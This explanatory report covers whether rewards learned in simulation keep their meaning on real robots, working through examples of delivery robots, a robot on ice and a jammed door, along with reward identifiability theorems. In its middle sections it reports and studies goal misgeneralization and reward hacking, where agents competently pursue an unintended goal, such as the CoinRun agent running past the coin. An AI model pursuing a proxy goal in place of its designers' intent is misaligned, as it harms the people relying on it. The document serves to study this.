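# Does an Objective Learned in Simulation Keep Its Meaning After Transfer to the Real World?

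## What is carried over when an agent leaves the simulator?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a machine's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on physical hardware. Engineers use it for robots that walk, grasp, fly and drive. Researchers do something similar with game-playing agents when they train on one set of levels and test on another. They usually measure success by performance, such as how often a robot reaches its destination or drops a cup once it leaves the simulator. But training also gives the agent an objective, usually a numerical score. The designers wrote or fitted that score in a world that differs from the one where the agent will work, so it may no longer represent what they meant.

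### The basic terms, on a delivery robot

Some wheeled robots carry food along the pavement from a restaurant to a customer's door. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes one that finds its way with a single camera and GPS. The *state* is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including its position, speed and battery charge, the wet leaves ahead, and the pedestrian about to step out. The robot gets only partial information about the state from its *observations*, which here are camera frames and a GPS fix. An *action* is a command it can issue, such as a speed for each wheel. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For example, braking very probably stops the robot within a short distance on dry concrete, but may not on wet leaves. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions,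 and is now usually a neural network.

A *reward function* scores each step. Suppose the designers give one point per metre of progress towards the door, subtract 20 for a collision and add 50 on arrival. A clean trip of 80 metres earns 130 points, and the same trip with one collision earns 110. That total is the *return*. Most training methods count later rewards for less, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

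return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π). Expected return depends on the dynamics as well as the reward, because the dynamics determine where each action leads. The same policy with the same reward function can therefore have different expected returns on concrete and on leaves.

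A published reward for a robot of this kind, from *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025), has more parts. It was used to train a navigation policy for wheeled and four-legged robots, in work with the delivery company Coco Robotics. The reward adds three groups of terms: reaching the goal without collisions, keeping to rules such as staying near the middle of the pavement, and moving smoothly, as a person would. None of them refers to food or a customer. They stand in for the *intended objective*, R, which is that dinner arrives and nobody gets hurt or annoyed on the way. The team's simulated benchmark counts a run as a success if the robot ends within a metre of the destination with fewer than three collisions, so a run can succeed even if the robot bumps a pedestrian twice and fails to meet R.

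### Why engineers train in simulation

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and a robot that is still exploring can damage itself or whatever is near it. Shi, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a lecture for a Stanford course, says that simulated practice is cheap, fast and safe, spares the hardware, and provides exact labels for free. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a humanoid project that generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

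Simulated practice also improves performance outside the simulator. In a study by He and colleagues, a wheeled robot succeeded in 51% of trials on real routes after reinforcement learning in simulation, compared with 32% for the same model trained only on recorded video.

### Physics, sensors and actions

The target environment can differ from the simulator in its physics. Shi separates wrong parameters from missing effects. If the simulated robot is two kilograms too light, someone can weigh the real one and correct the figure. But if the simulator doesn't model how a tyre deforms, adjusting the friction parameter won't add that effect. Simulators often model contact poorly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators replace real contact with points, simplified friction and springs to save computing time, so a wheel that climbs a simulated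 kerb may slip on a stone one.

Delay also matters when an agent leaves the simulator. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) points out that many simulators pause the physics until the policy has produced a command, so each command seems to take effect at once. A real robot keeps moving while the policy computes. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a camera-guided warehouse robot whose onboard computer issued five to eight commands a second. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, such a robot travels 19 to 30 centimetres between commands. The simulation software the team started with left out the motors and moved the robot directly to its next position, so they had to write controllers that obeyed physics.

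Sensors also differ. Simulated cameras often lack lens flare and shutter distortion, and simulated noise is usually a fixed random jitter, whereas real noise varies with light, temperature and motion. The warehouse test shows how much appearance alone can affect performance. Abi Hana and colleagues trained two policies on the same simulated layouts, but one also trained on a photorealistic copy of every episode. On a simulated obstacle course, the two policies had success rates of 72% and 71%. In the real hall, the policy trained without the photorealistic copies fell to 55%, while the one trained with them reached 83%. Each figure from the hall is based on about 30 runs, and the simulated course matched the real one only approximately, so the ranking of the two policies is more reliable than the size of the gap.

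A more serious sensor problem for the objective than blur is that a simulator holds quantities no instrument on the robot can measure. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) splits the simulated state into what the robot's sensors register and "privileged" information, such as the exact position of its body. Rewards often use privileged information. The delivery robot's 20-point penalty is easy to apply in simulation, where the software logs every contact. On a real pavement, the robot may have only a bump sensor, which misses a brush against a coat. The same behaviour then earns different rewards in simulation and in reality, as Aljalbout and colleagues note.

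Finally, the available actions can change. Motor controllers on real hardware contain filters and limits that the manufacturer does not disclose, so the same command produces a different motion than it did in the simulator. Engineers may also change the actions deliberately, for example by giving the robot a base that can slide sideways, an arm with one joint fewer, or a gripper for opening gates. New actions allow behaviours that the designers never had to score. If the reward penalizes only collisions of the chassis, a delivery robot with an arm can push a parked bicycle out of its way without penalty.

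How to count such differences is partly a matter of definition. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the mismatch between the two environments, from the *performance gap* of a given policy:

performance gap = | J(π) in simulation − J(π) in reality |

Both terms in that subtraction use the same reward function, so a policy can have a performance gap of zero even when its reward is wrong in both places, or right in the simulator and wrong outside it. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats the objective separately, listing a reward gap beside the gaps in observation, action and dynamics. *Physical AI* describes an "objective gap", in which simulated success is not real success. Its example is a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth and receives the maximum score, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

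### Training across many simulators

*Domain randomization* is among the most widely used answers to physics and sensors that nobody can measure exactly. Engineers train one policy across a large family of simulators with different masses, frictions, delays or lighting, and look for the policy with the best average return:

maximize over π: average of J(π, μ), with μ drawn from ρ

μ stands for the settings of one simulator and ρ for the distribution from which they are drawn. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) varied 95 such settings for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target, including the mass of each link, the height of the table and the time between actions. The policy had a memory, so it could use its recent movements to adjust to the current physics, and it worked on a real arm without further training.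 Wider ranges are not always better. Lee warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may act conservatively even on the robot it suits best. Only the physics varies in the formula above. The reward function is the same in every simulator, so if its success test rewards the wrong outcome, adding more simulators will not correct it.

### Where the reward comes from

Designers often write the reward by hand, as in the examples so far, but a handwritten reward can leave out parts of the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that merges onto a busy motorway and earns a point whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but omits the distance to the cars in front and behind, which requires more terms and tuning.

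The alternative is a *learned reward*, R̂, which an algorithm fits to data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations, such as recordings of people steering the delivery robot by remote control, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice. Arora and Doshi stress that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere.

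People can also compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A *preference model* is a reward fitted to such choices, and the usual link between score and choice is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over all the steps in clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

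P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings determines the odds of a win. Training adjusts R̂ until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the formula to driving, where annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two manoeuvres.

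The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both changes no prediction. The comparisons also constrain R̂ only on the kinds of clip that people saw. If every clip came from a simulator, the scores for real pavements are extrapolations.

A newer source of rewards is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which can score how well a video of the robot matches a written description of the task.

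### What crosses the gap

Engineers may take the reward itself into the target environment, either to train a new policy there or to grade the behaviour of an existing one. The reward keeps its meaning if R̂ ranks the behaviours that are possible in the target in the same order as R. Their values can differ, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every step is also harmless if all trips last equally long, but if a trip ends when the robot reaches the door, a bonus for each step can give the robot a higher total for taking longer. Grading requires less of R̂ than training does. A company that scores last week's deliveries needs R̂ to be accurate only for the trips that took place. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which can include trips nobody had imagined when they fitted the reward.

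According to an old argument, which Arora and Doshi attribute to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, rewards transfer well because a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the preferences behind it stay the same. This is plausible for the expert's real preferences, but an estimate of them is less reliable, since several estimates can fit the same demonstrations and still assign different rewards on a street the expert never drove.

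Often only the policy is transferred, as with the pushing arm, the warehouse robot and the pavement robot described above. During training, Peng and colleagues used a second network that estimated future return and received the simulator's true masses and frictions as input. The policy did not receive those values and did not need the second network on the real arm. Once the delivery robot is on the street, it therefore does not have to compute a reward, and there is no ranking to inspect. Only the goal that the robot's behaviour serves can keep or lose its meaning. If every simulated customer lived at the end of a row of houses, the policy may have learned to drive to the end of the row. When an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. Evidence of which goal the robot learned has to come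 from its behaviour, preferably on streets where the customer's door is not at the end of the row.

A planner keeps its score after transfer and uses it continually. In model predictive control, which Lee describes in detail, the robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions from its current state, carries out the first action and plans again. A learned score used in that loop has to rank predicted outcomes correctly from real sensor readings several times a second. Aljalbout and colleagues identify controllers that need rewards while they run as the most affected when a reward depends on simulator-only data. An error in R̂ affects the next command, but designers can correct the score without training a new policy.

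A planner can also fail because its model of the dynamics is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes dry concrete, but the robot is driving on wet leaves. The model predicts that braking late will stop the robot short of a pedestrian, and R̂ rightly gives that predicted outcome a high score. The robot then slides into the pedestrian because the prediction was false, even though the score still meant what the designers intended.

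## How can a changed goal be told apart from a lost skill?

Two delivery robots can hit a pedestrian for different reasons. One has the right reward but misjudges how far it will slide on wet leaves. The other brakes late because its reward gives too many points for speed. Better predictions of braking distance would help the first robot but could leave the second as dangerous as before. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard for when a learned reward R̂ still means the same as the intended objective R, and a way to measure how much of a failure comes from the reward.

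### Three standards for "same meaning"

The strictest standard is that R̂ and R give the same numbers. Engineers need this when the size of the score matters, for example when they subtract a penalty from it. Suppose a fast trip scores 100 points under R and a slow one scores 80, and R̂ doubles both scores. Both rewards rank the fast trip higher. If the engineers then subtract 30 points from the fast trip for the extra battery charge, the slow trip scores higher under R, by 80 to 70, but the fast trip still scores higher under R̂, by 170 to 160. A fixed alarm, such as recalling any robot whose trip scores below 60, also becomes unreliable when the scores are doubled.

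A looser standard is that both rewards put behaviours in the same order. That is enough for sorting past trips from best to worst, but not always for choosing a policy. A policy produces different trips with different probabilities, and averaging over them requires the sizes of the differences as well as their order. Suppose R gives 10 points for a hot dinner, 6 for a lukewarm one and 0 for none, while R̂ gives 10, 2 and 0. A cautious policy always delivers lukewarm food, and a risky one delivers hot food half the time and loses the order otherwise. The risky policy averages 5 points under both rewards, while the cautious one averages 6 under R and 2 under R̂. The two rewards therefore favour different policies, although they rank individual trips identically. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022)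 explains that, in general, error-free comparisons between trips reveal only an order, which is insufficient where chance affects outcomes. Comparisons with errors can reveal more. If people disagree more often when two trips are close in reward, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, then the rate of disagreement shows how large the difference is.

The third standard ignores everything except the best policy, but requires agreement under the new dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward that meets it *disentangled*. Take a set of possible dynamics, such as dry concrete, wet leaves and ice. R̂ is disentangled with respect to R and that set if

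best policy for R̂ under T = best policy for R under T, for every T in the set

If the set of dynamics contains only the simulator's, a learned reward can pass and still be wrong in the real world. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places an agent can reach. In a food delivery version of it, the customer wants dinner left at the front door, or failing that in the porch, with the street as the last choice. The learned reward also ranks the front door first, but it ranks the street above the porch. The mistake goes unnoticed as long as the robot can reach the front door. If a locked gate blocks the way, the robot leaves dinner on the street instead of in the porch.

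The right standard depends on how the reward will be used. Two rewards are interchangeable for a given use if they lead to the same result, and Skalse and colleagues call the errors a use can tolerate its "ambiguity tolerance". The third standard is enough for training a new policy with a perfect optimizer. Real training often stops at a policy that is good but not the best, so they suggest it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. A planner with uncertain predictions also needs the sizes of the differences to be right.

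Exact agreement on the best policy is also a lot to expect from a finite set of demonstrations. Fu and colleagues left to future work a version that allows for some loss, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) supplied one. It calls a learned reward ε-transferable if, under every dynamics in a given set, the reward's best policy scores within ε of the best possible result on the expert's true reward. This definition replaces a yes-or-no verdict with an amount of loss that engineers can compare with losses from other causes.

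### Splitting a shortfall into two gaps

The split below is this report's own bookkeeping device, not an established measure. Each J in it is the expected return in the target environment under the intended objective R.

shortfall = J(best policy for R) − J(deployed policy)

= [J(best policy for R) − J(best policy for R̂)] + [J(best policy for R̂) − J(deployed policy)]

The first bracketed term is the *goal gap*, which is what the designers would lose even if the agent pursued R̂ perfectly. The rest is the *capability gap*, which is what they lose because the deployed policy differs from one that pursues R̂ perfectly. That perfect policy's return cancels when the two gaps are added, so they always sum to the whole shortfall, which researchers usually call regret. The goal gap is close to the quantity that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound with ε, except that their returns include an extra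 term for the policy's randomness.

No policy can score higher on R than the best policy for R, so the goal gap is never negative. The capability gap can be negative, because an agent that is bad at maximizing a wrong R̂ may do better by the designers' standards than a perfect maximizer would. A small shortfall is therefore weak evidence that R̂ is right, since the agent's failures to maximize R̂ can offset the errors in R̂.

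Ties between policies need a rule, because policies that are equally good under R̂ may be very different under R. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) restate the definition of a disentangled reward in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they rule out ties by assuming, for simplicity, that each state has a single best action. Others, including Fu and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, add a bonus for randomness to the return, which leaves exactly one best policy. But the bonus also changes which policy is best. If the size of the bonus is fixed, doubling a reward makes the best policy less random, so even a harmless change of scale produces a different policy.

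A third solution is to compare whole sets of policies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call an environment "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. They call it "possibly distinguishing" if at least one of the proxy's best policies falls short of the best result on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. The split can be made similarly cautious by using the policy with the lowest return under R among those that tie for the highest return under R̂. The goal gap is then the largest loss in return under R that a perfect maximizer of R̂ could cause.

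### One robot on ice, two explanations

Suppose a robot has only two policies. Policy A turns the wheels at 2.0 metres per second and policy B at 1.0. The designers want the robot to travel quickly, so R is ground speed. In the simulator the wheels never slip, so ground speed equals wheel speed, and the designers chose A because it travels twice as fast as B. On ice, A mostly spins its wheels and covers 0.4 metres per second, while B keeps some grip and covers 0.9. B is therefore the best available policy on ice, and the shortfall from using A is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 metres per second.

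How the shortfall divides depends on what R̂ measures:

| On ice, with A deployed | R̂ is wheel speed | R̂ is ground speed |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for R̂ | A | B |
| Ground speed of that policy | 0.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| Goal gap | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Capability gap | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

If R̂ is wheel speed, the robot is doing the wrong task perfectly well, and the whole shortfall is goal gap. If R̂ is ground speed, the reward is right but the robot's policy no longer suits the surface, so the whole shortfall is capability gap. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so a video of it on the ice would not tell them apart. More data from the simulator would not either, because the two rewards give the same score to every trip there. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the simulator is non-distinguishing, and the ice is distinguishing for any C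 below 0.5.

With the same numbers, the capability gap can be negative. Suppose R̂ is wheel speed, but a weak motor controller cannot reach 2.0, so the robot ends up running B. It covers 0.9 metres per second, so the shortfall is zero. The goal gap is still 0.5, but the capability gap of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 cancels it. Fixing the motor controller would slow the robot from 0.9 to 0.4 metres per second.

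A tie can also hide a bad reward. If R̂ gives one point whenever the wheels turn, A and B score the same. The cautious rule then gives a goal gap of 0.5. Designers who deployed B would see no shortfall, but only by luck.

### The retraining test

The two columns of the table differ in the ground speed of the best policy for R̂, which the *retraining test* estimates. Engineers freeze R̂, use it to train a new policy from scratch in the target environment, and score the result by R. In the ice example, they would get A if R̂ is wheel speed and B if it is ground speed. With only two policies, "training" means scoring both on the ice with R̂ and keeping the one that scores higher. A neural network has too many possible settings to score them all, so a real test needs a full training run. The new policy has to be trained from scratch because one that starts from A may stay close to it, and a low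 score caused by A's behavior would then be wrongly attributed to R̂.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) had already used this procedure for another purpose in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze rewards learned from preferences, trained randomly initialized agents on them and scored those agents by the true reward. The new agents trained in the same environment where the reward had been learned, so the test checks whether a new agent can learn from the reward at all. Testing transfer also requires changing the environment, a refinement that Gleave and colleagues credit to Fu and colleagues.

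Gleave and colleagues point out that a policy can perform badly even when its reward matches what people want, because the training algorithm may fail to maximize that reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the same criticism of judging rewards by the behaviour of policies trained on them. As a control, engineers can train a second fresh policy directly on R, in the same environment, with the same algorithm and for equally long. Suppose the policy trained on R̂ reaches 0.5 metres per second on the ice and the control reaches only 0.6, when 0.9 is possible. Most of the deficit then comes from the training, and the reward accounts for perhaps 0.1 metres per second. The control is imperfect, because one reward may be easier to learn from than another even if both have the same best policy. It also requires measuring R throughout training, which is often impractical and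 may be why the team learned a reward in the first place. Scoring only the finished policy is much easier, and on the ice it would require only a tape measure and a stopwatch.

A good result applies only to the environment in which the engineers ran the test. They would miss the street-above-porch mistake on any day the gate was open. The result may also depend on how long the policy was trained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes rewards that researchers corrected with human feedback and then used to train new policies. The new policies were near-optimal in three simulated tasks: traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the researchers trained for substantially more steps than they had used while repairing the reward. The paper recommends keeping to the original number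 of steps, which is sensible for someone who wants a working policy. Anyone testing the reward should also train for longer, because the goal gap is defined by the best policy for R̂ and longer training may come closer to that policy.

### Better predictions can make things worse

The distinction matters most when engineers decide what to repair. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using a learned reward model and a learned transition model, which predicts the next state. Improving the transition model would normally make the agent more competent in unfamiliar conditions, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent becomes better at planning towards the wrong goal.

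The ice robot can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose R̂ is ground speed and the planner's transition model assumes that wheels never slip. The planner picks A, and the robot moves at 0.4 metres per second. When the model is corrected to include slipping on ice, the planner switches to B and the robot reaches 0.9. Now suppose R̂ is wheel speed, and the model wrongly predicts that the motor will stall if the robot tries to run at 2.0 on ice. The planner therefore picks B, and the robot moves at 0.9. When the model is corrected, the planner switches to A and the robot slows to 0.4. The goal gap is 0.5 both before and after this correction, but the model's error had been hiding it.

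Ngo and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. It requires a biased reward and a prediction error that counteracts the bias. Many prediction errors don't, and correcting those is harmless even if the reward is wrong. Still, the argument is a practical reason for engineers to test the reward before they improve the model, since a better model can either remove a shortfall or create one.

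Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pursuing a wrong goal might be more dangerous than losing a skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. This difference is less clear for a robot on a pavement, because an accident caused by incompetence can kill someone, while a robot that competently maximizes wheel speed may only spin its wheels in place on ice.

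### Reading a goal from behaviour

The retraining test needs a reward to retrain on, but a goal that a policy has learned by itself is not written down anywhere. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level instead. If this correct reward is entered as R̂ in the split above, the goal gap is zero and the whole shortfall counts as capability gap, even though the agent was plainly competent at reaching the end of the level. To capture the agent's wrong goal, R̂ has to be the objective that its behaviour serves, which someone has to infer.

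One way to tell a changed goal from a lost skill is to use Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. In that paper, an *agent* is a system described by the function it optimizes, and a *device* is one described by a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. The definition of goal misgeneralization works in four steps.

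1. List candidate explanations of both kinds, many possible reward functions R′ and many possible devices d, and give each a prior weight.
2. For each candidate, work out how probable it makes the observed path τ. For a device, this is the probability that running its rule produces the path. For an agent, a common assumption is that a path becomes exponentially more probable as its reward rises.
3. Average within each kind, using the weights:

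   p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R′) × weight of R′

   p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × weight of d

4. The policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is on average greater than p_device(τ) for the paths it takes there.

If the agent explanation is more probable, we can also use Bayes' rule to find the most likely goal. The probability of each goal R′ given the path τ is proportional to p(τ | R′) times the goal's prior weight. Langosco and colleagues call the goal found this way the *behavioral objective*.

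The researchers tested the definition with scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths took the shortest route to where the goal used to be. The formula gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent had produced them, as it did for paths to the correct goal. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorized a single route, and wandered at random unless they happened to cross it. For these, the probability was about 7%. The formula therefore sorted the paths correctly, but the researchers had designed them to be clear cases. They acknowledge that a useful list of candidate goals is generally hard to define, and that the sums quickly become unmanageable in large environments.

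The ice robot would be a hard case even on a small grid. Policy A always turns its wheels at 2.0 metres per second. A maximizer of wheel speed and a device with one fixed output would both do this, so the answer would depend mostly on the prior weights.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term differently and also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise they call it a capability failure. They count a system as capable of a task if engineers can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training it from scratch. If a few minutes of practice on the ice with the right reward were enough to make the robot slow its wheels, it would count as having had the skill all along. They describe this test as provisional, and "quickly" has no agreed threshold. Their definition requires only that the network's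 behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the network represent one, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

### Can anyone separate the two in practice?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that a wrong goal can be clearly distinguished from a missing skill outside clean examples. She discusses an image classifier for skin tumours that learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because they tended to appear beside malignant tumours in its training photographs. The classifier fails on more varied photographs. One could say it has the wrong goal, because it has become good at predicting which tumours come with rulers, or that it lacks a skill, because it cannot recognize malignancy. Hadshar argues that in real settings a wrong goal will often come with a capability failure. She adds that researchers observe only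 what a system does, so they cannot know which goal it has learned, or whether it has one.

Some failures are easier to classify. In slides on their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. Because the agent cannot see properly, nobody would attribute its failure to a new goal. The tumour classifier falls between this agent and the one that runs past the coin.

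Where a learned reward exists as a separate function, R̂, the retraining test answers much of the objection. Engineers can train on R̂ again and see what behavior it produces, rather than guess the goal of the robot on the ice. They also do not have to assign each failure to a single category, because both gaps are matters of degree and can occur together. The test is only as good as the training run, which must take place in the target environment or in a simulator that reproduces the relevant physics. In a simulator where wheels never slip, the wheel-speed reward would pass again.

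The test does not help much with goals that exist only inside a policy. Training a fresh tumour classifier on correct labels and varied photographs would show that the labels were fine, but not whether the first classifier had the wrong goal or was bad at recognising tumours. Hadshar suggests that this may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. That view is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw a system, but less helpful for deciding how to repair one.

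Hadshar also draws some reassurance from the overlap. If wrong goals tend to come with visible incompetence, people are unlikely to deploy the systems that have them. This depends on where people test those systems. The robot that maximizes wheel speed looks competent in the simulator and on dry ground, so its designers would find the fault before deployment only if they tested it on ice.

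## Why can a reward learned under one physics be wrong under another?

No amount of simulated driving can show whether the ice robot's reward is wheel speed or ground speed. A reward is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the *feasible set* in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly may return any reward in that set.

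The extra candidate rewards are often harmless in the training environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that unlimited demonstrations from two standard kinds of imperfect expert determine the ranking of all policies, as long as the environment stays the same. But two candidates that rank every policy the same way in the simulator may rank them differently under other physics.

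### Two changes that leave demonstrations the same

Skalse and colleagues describe a feasible set by the changes one can make to a reward without changing the data. The two changes that matter most for transfer concern rewards of the form R(s, a, s′), which score a step by the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced *potential shaping* in 1999. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states that end the trip. The new reward is

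R̂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state with a high potential and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If a pedestrian crossing has a potential of 100, every other place has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the delivery robot gains 99 points when it reaches the crossing and loses 100 when it leaves on the next step. One step of discounting reduces that loss to 99, so the two cancel. Over a whole trip, shaping only subtracts the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Potential shaping therefore preserves the order of policies under any physics.

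The cancellation does depend on the discount factor. If engineers reuse this R̂ with γ = 0.95, the robot still gains 99 points at the crossing, but the later loss now counts for only 95. Passing through the crossing is now worth 4 points, enough to justify a pointless detour. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor prevents the gain and loss from cancelling, except in environments where actions make no difference. Engineers could easily change γ without thinking of it as part of the objective. Discounting applies per step, so a team whose real robot issues fewer commands per second may adjust γ to keep its planning horizon the same in seconds.

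The other change, *S′-redistribution*, depends on the physics itself. Many actions have uncertain results. S′-redistribution moves reward from one possible result of an action to another while keeping the action's average reward the same:

average of R̂(s, a, s′) = average of R(s, a, s′), for every s and a

Both averages use T_sim, the simulator's probabilities for the next state s′. An expert who compares actions by expected return will make the same choices under both rewards. A next state with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so R̂ can take any value there.

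### A door that jams

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a building with a heavy door. It can push the door or leave the food outside, and either action ends the trip. In the simulator, a push opens the door half the time and jams it half the time. The intended objective R gives 2 points for an open door, 0 for a jammed door and 0.5 for food left outside. The learned reward R̂ swaps the two door scores, giving 0 for an open door and 2 for a jammed one.

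| | R | R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 2 | 0 |
| Door jams | 0 | 2 |
| Food left outside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for pushing in simulation (jams 50%) | 1 | 1 |
| Average for pushing the real door (jams 10%) | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In simulation, both rewards favour pushing, by 1 point to 0.5. An expert would push under either reward, and an expert who sometimes made mistakes would make them equally often under both. A new policy trained on R̂ in the simulator would also push, and would score as well on R as any policy could.

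The real door jams only 10% of the time. Pushing it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points under R, but 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under R̂. A robot that maximizes R̂ now leaves the food outside because the real door jams less often than the simulated one. The goal gap is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 points.

A smaller change in the physics would not have exposed the error. Under R̂, pushing is worth twice the probability of a jam, so the robot switches only when that probability falls below 25%. If the real door jammed 40% of the time, the robot would still make the right choice under R̂.

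### How little the physics has to change

The door is one case of a general result, Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues. Take any reward R, any two sets of dynamics T_sim and T_real, and any list of target values L(s, a), one for each action in each state. Then some R̂ differs from R only by S′-redistribution under T_sim and yet satisfies

average of R̂(s, a, s′) under T_real = L(s, a)

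for every state and action where T_sim and T_real differ. Wherever an action has different odds in the real world, then, data that are blind to S′-redistribution put no limit on what the learned reward makes that action worth. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to sim-to-real transfer, where the simulator's dynamics differ slightly from the real ones.

The proof needs only two equations per action. Call the learned scores x for an open door and y for a jammed one. To match the simulator data, pushing must be worth 1 point there. Let the real door jam 49% of the time instead of 50%, and let the target be a real value of 0.2:

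0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.51x + 0.49y = 0.2

The solution is x = −39 and y = 41. Such equations always have a solution when the two sets of odds differ, because each set sums to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other.

Capping R̂ is a partial defence, because a difference of one percentage point in the odds required absurdly large scores. If engineers know that no outcome deserves more than 2 points in either direction, they can limit R̂ to that range. The two door scores then differ by at most 4, so changing the odds by one percentage point moves the value of pushing by at most 0.04, too little to overturn a lead of 1 to 0.5. But the cap helps only when the physics differs slightly or the options are far apart in value. The reversed scores of 0 and 2 are within the cap, and they still fail when the jam rate falls from 50% to 10%.

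Skalse and Abate use the result about average rewards to derive one about behaviour. Their Theorem 52 covers any data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. If the two environments differ in the outcome probabilities of even one action in one state, such data cannot guarantee that R̂ and R have the same best policies in the new environment. The proof takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ and adjusts its learned value so that it is among the best actions under R̂ exactly when it is not among the best under R.

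The paper also measures how far apart the candidate rewards can be, on a scale from 0, for rewards that order all policies identically, to 1, for a reward and its exact opposite. After any change in the dynamics, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1. This holds whatever the true reward is, so choosing a simple or well-understood task does not remove the problem.

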